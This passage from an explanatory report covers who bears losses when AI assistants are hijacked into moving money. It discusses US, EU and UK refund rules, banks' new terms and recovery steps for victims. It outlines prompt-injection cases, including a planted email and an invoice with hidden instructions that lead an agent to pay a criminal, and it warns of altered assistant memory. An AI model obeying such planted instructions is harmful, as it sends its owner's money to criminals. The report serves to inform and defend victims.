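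Approval by passkey has a head start because many people already have a passkey. The FIDO Alliance counted 7 billion passkeys by November 2026, and in its index of passkey use, 90% of accounts could have one and 42% did. *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a similar picture from the password manager Dashlane, where passkey logins have grown quickly from a low base.

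Smaller sites are much further behind. Judging by Bhardwaj and Sastry's scan, probably nine in ten of the less popular sites they checked couldn't request passkey approval.

For services that support none of these methods, the authenticator in Ganesan's design would fetch an ordinary token, keep it away from the model and record the action as low-trust. 1Password already does something similar with passwords for Claude, and assistants will probably have to work this way at most sites for some years. The site still could not tell the assistant from the owner, so it could not give the assistant less access than she has.

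## Who bears the loss, and how does a victim regain control?

Most websites can't tell an assistant from its owner, which leads to disputes when money goes missing. The bank has a record of a correct login and an ordinary payment, but the customer says she never wanted to make the payment. In the US, the outcome depends mostly on a definition that regulators wrote with people in mind.

### What counts as unauthorised in the US

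Regulation E is the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that gives the consumer no benefit (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014).

The definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device", unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) defines an access device as a card, code or other means of access to the account. A customer who gives an assistant her bank login has probably handed over an access device.

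CFPB's official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies the exception to family members and co-workers. If a woman lets her nephew pay a $50 bill from her account and he sends $500, she bears the whole loss. But a transfer is unauthorised if the person making it got the access device from her through fraud or robbery.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that US law usually limits a customer's share of the loss to $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for other transfers, if the transfer was unauthorised and she reported it in time. These limits don't apply to transfers she authorised.

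Whether the exception covers a hijacked assistant depends on how the hijacking worked. Nobody has tested these cases in court, so the results below are inferences from the rule's wording.

| What happened | Probable result under Regulation E | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant misunderstood her and paid too much | She bears the loss | She gave it access, and it exceeded its authority |
| A planted email made the assistant pay a stranger | Unclear | The stranger never had the login, and the assistant did |
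| A thief took her bank login from the assistant and used it himself | The bank refunds most of it | She never gave the thief access |
| A thief read a bank code through an assistant that had no permission to make payments | The bank refunds most of it | She never authorised anyone to make transfers |

The planted email is the hard case. The bank can argue that the assistant is like the nephew. The customer can reply that the stranger who wrote the email really started the transfer, and that she gave him nothing. But the comment on fraud covers people who obtained the access device, and the stranger never obtained it.

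She can also argue that software isn't a "person". Chargeflow, which sells software for payment disputes, notes that Regulation E doesn't address whether an AI agent counts as one. But if the assistant is only a tool, a court might treat the transfer as her own. The comparison with a human helper also favours the bank, because she would probably have no claim for an unauthorised transfer if the nephew fell for a fake invoice while paying her bills.

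Lawyers who advise on payments mostly expect customers to bear the loss. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, calls the question between customer and bank "largely settled". In Goodwin's view, someone who gives credentials to a human or an AI is responsible for what follows, unless the bank had notice that the permission had ended or broke its own security procedures. A January 2026 paper by the CBA, a trade group for retail banks, more cautiously concludes that consumers "may be liable" for their agents' mistakes. Goodwin's position fits the first row of the table well but is less convincing for the third, where the person moving the money never had the customer's permission.

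### What the banks' terms add

In October 2026 several large US banks moved to restrict outside AI assistants' access to customers' accounts. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let these assistants log in or make transactions. Bank of America limited their access until it could work out who is liable for payments an AI authorises, and wants a human to approve money leaving an account. JPMorgan Chase said it would block them too. Banks also have a commercial motive, since an assistant could move idle deposits to a competitor that pays more interest.

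The banks then changed their terms to cover customers who use assistants anyway. In November, Citi (2026) added a section that cautions against outside AI agents and makes customers responsible for what the agents do. According to 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*, a Korean news report that draws on the US technology press, if a customer gives an agent her login, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised. If the login leaks, Citi also treats as authorised whatever anyone else does with it. Citi takes on no duty to check that an agent's actions match the customer's instructions, unless the law requires it.

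Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The agreement itself seems firmer, as *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) quotes it as treating an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". The terms took effect on 24 November, and PNC and Citizens made similar changes that month.

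Citi's rule on leaked logins conflicts with the third row of the table, because the customer never gave the thief anything. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the statute behind Regulation E, bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. Citi could argue that its term only defines whom the customer has authorised, and so doesn't waive a right. A court might reject that argument, because it would let a bank define almost any theft as authorised.

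In December 2026, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining banks' liability policies. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting AI agent losses to customers. Neither examination has produced a published ruling. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November, and lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* said the dispute could end in litigation.

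Payment networks' own rules may decide most claims until courts or legislatures settle how to classify these transactions. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, predicts that the networks' rules will settle the question long before then.

### What the assistant's maker owes

OpenAI's and Anthropic's warnings about codes and logins are safety advice, and they don't settle who pays when a code leaks through a mailbox the assistant is allowed to read.

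Goodwin thinks the greater legal risk lies in disputes between users and the platforms that make payments for them. Anthropic has refunded some fraudulent purchases made through Claude accounts, but a company that gives refunds voluntarily can stop. An arbitrator made T-Mobile pay for a SIM swap, although T-Mobile had a specific legal duty to protect customers' information. No court or arbitrator appears to have made the maker of an AI assistant pay for an account takeover.

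### Refunds in the EU and the UK

A customer's carelessness matters more in the EU and UK than in the US. Under the EU's 2015 payment services directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, though the customer may have to bear up to €50. If she was grossly negligent with her login or codes, she can be made to bear the whole loss. The UK has nearly the same rule, with a limit of £35. Under Regulation E in the US, a bank can't make a customer bear more of the loss because she was negligent, but it can if she reports the loss late.

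| | US | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's share of an unauthorised payment | Up to $50 if she reports a stolen login within two business days, up to $500 after that | Up to €50 | Up to £35 |
| Effect of gross negligence | None | She can bear the whole loss | She can bear the whole loss |
| Refund if a criminal tricks her into paying | No general federal right | No general right yet | Usually, up to £85,000, for transfers within the UK |
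| Refund if a criminal tricks her assistant into paying | Untested | Untested | Untested |

The $500 limit no longer fully protects a customer who leaves an unauthorised transfer unreported for more than 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing it. She can then be liable for all later transfers that a report would have prevented.

It isn't clear whether giving a code to an assistant is gross negligence. The directive requires customers to take reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, and its preamble describes storing them next to a payment card, where others can easily find them, as an example of gross negligence. A bank could argue that letting an assistant read a mailbox full of codes is similar. A customer could reply that millions of people connect their mail to assistants made by large companies, and that the bank chose to email the code. If the bank didn't ask for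 two independent proofs of identity, she normally bears none of the loss unless she committed the fraud herself.

Britain also requires refunds for some payments that customers make themselves. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses who are tricked into sending a bank transfer. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, says that the sending and receiving firms each pay half of the refund, which is capped at £85,000. It warns that applying the same approach to payments made by AI agents could expose payment firms to large losses, because agents can approve payments quickly.

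RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, describes a case that fits neither kind of refund. A small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A criminal emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money. The business gave the agent permission in advance, which British law allows, so its bank can argue that the business authorised the payment. The scam refund covers deception of "a consumer", but here the criminal deceived software.

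RUSI's example suggests that the scope of the permission should matter. An owner who lets an agent pay known suppliers using verified bank details hasn't obviously agreed to payments anywhere else. If she lets it choose whom to pay, her claim is weaker. The British Treasury has put agentic payments out to consultation, so the rules may change. In November 2025 the EU agreed on a new payments regulation that adds refunds for people deceived by criminals posing as their bank, but the 2015 rules still apply during the transition.

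### What to do first

If money is missing, the victim should first call the bank and ask it to recall the payment. The FBI also advises filing a complaint with full transaction details, even if the loss is small.

She should also tell the bank that the assistant no longer has permission to make transfers. Under the exception in Regulation E, she stays liable for the assistant's transfers until the bank is notified, and disconnecting the assistant doesn't notify the bank. For human delegates, Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) gives the bank a reasonable opportunity to act on the notice, so it helps to call early.

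Then she can shut the intruder out. Changing passwords isn't enough, because session tokens and connectors can keep working after a password change. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre tells people with hacked accounts to check their email for unwanted forwarding rules and to log out every device and app. With an assistant involved, a sensible order is:

1. Use a device that the intruder hasn't touched, or clean the infected one first.
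2. Sign out all of the assistant's sessions and revoke its connectors. Revoke them in the mail or calendar account too, in case the intruder still controls the chatbot account.
3. Secure the phone number and the mailbox. Ask the phone company to lock the number. Give the mailbox a new password and, if possible, a passkey, and remove any recovery address, device or passkey the owner doesn't recognise.
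4. Secure the bank and the password manager, then every account for which the mailbox holds a reset notice. Sign out each one separately.
5. Replace whatever the assistant could read or use, including stored passwords, API keys and the keys that generate authenticator codes.

Recovery starts with the phone number and mailbox because an intruder who still controls them can reset the new passwords on other accounts within minutes. If the victim's phone has lost service, which may mean a SIM swap, she should call the phone company before securing the mailbox.

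### How much money comes back

In 2025, the FBI's recovery team took on 3,900 incidents and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake, or 58%. Of the frozen money, $507 million came from 3,574 domestic incidents and $172 million from 326 international ones. A freeze stops the money from being moved again, but the victim still has to get it back.

These incidents aren't typical. The average attempted theft was about $298,000, roughly four times the average loss in the FBI's account takeover complaints. The team acted in about one case for every 260 complaints the bureau received that year. It froze about half of the $65 million that victims aged 60 and over reported losing. Someone who has lost $500 should still file a complaint, but she shouldn't assume she has a 58% chance of recovering the money.

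A case from August 2025 shows why an official complaint is worth filing. Home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a criminal posing as their lawyers. They told their bank, and the real lawyers tried unsuccessfully to contact the receiving bank. After the buyers complained to the FBI, its team asked the receiving bank to freeze the money, and the bank reported that the full amount was still there.

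Stolen money may be harder to freeze when a criminal works through an assistant, because the owner may notice the theft later. Her phone service still works, and the payment comes from her usual device. A consultant quoted in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* says banks that check identity only at login are already at a disadvantage in spotting fraud.

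### Proving that it wasn't you

An ordinary thief often leaves signs of an unfamiliar device, as cyborghound found in Google's log. Jason Weitzman had no such evidence, and Chase held the use of his usual internet address against him.

Under US law, the bank has the burden of proving that a transfer was authorised. In the EU and the UK, a record that someone used the correct login isn't necessarily enough to prove it. These rules help the customer, but she still has to explain why a payment to a stranger came from her own computer. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) notes that the bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised. A signed mandate could provide evidence of that authorisation, but few purchases have one.

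The assistant's history may be the best record available. It can show what the owner asked for, which message the assistant read next and what it did afterwards. The owner should save a copy after cutting off the intruder and before deleting anything. Someone who controlled the assistant account could have deleted conversations, so a missing record doesn't prove that nothing happened. The assistant's maker may have better logs, and the owner should ask for them before the company deletes them.

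### Checking the assistant itself

A bank account works normally again once the intruder is out and the money is back, but an intruder's changes to an assistant may remain in effect. If the assistant runs on the owner's computer, someone may have changed its settings files. If it's a chatbot, an intruder may have added a connector or a task that starts whenever new mail arrives. Weitzman blamed an add-on, which signing out wouldn't remove. She needs to check the settings files, connectors, tasks and add-ons before she reconnects her mail.

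Altered memory is harder to find. A false entry can look like any other fact the assistant has stored, and changing the password doesn't remove it. With OpenClaw, the owner can compare the memory files with an old backup, if she has one. With a chatbot, she can read the saved memories, but old conversations may also influence its answers, and few people will reread a year of them. Deleting both the memories and the conversations is safer, but it also erases everything useful the assistant had learned.

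There seems to be no recorded crime in which someone altered an assistant's memory to defraud its owner. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner raised the risk that an assistant might repeat a fake bank's phone number, so a victim should call the number printed on her card.
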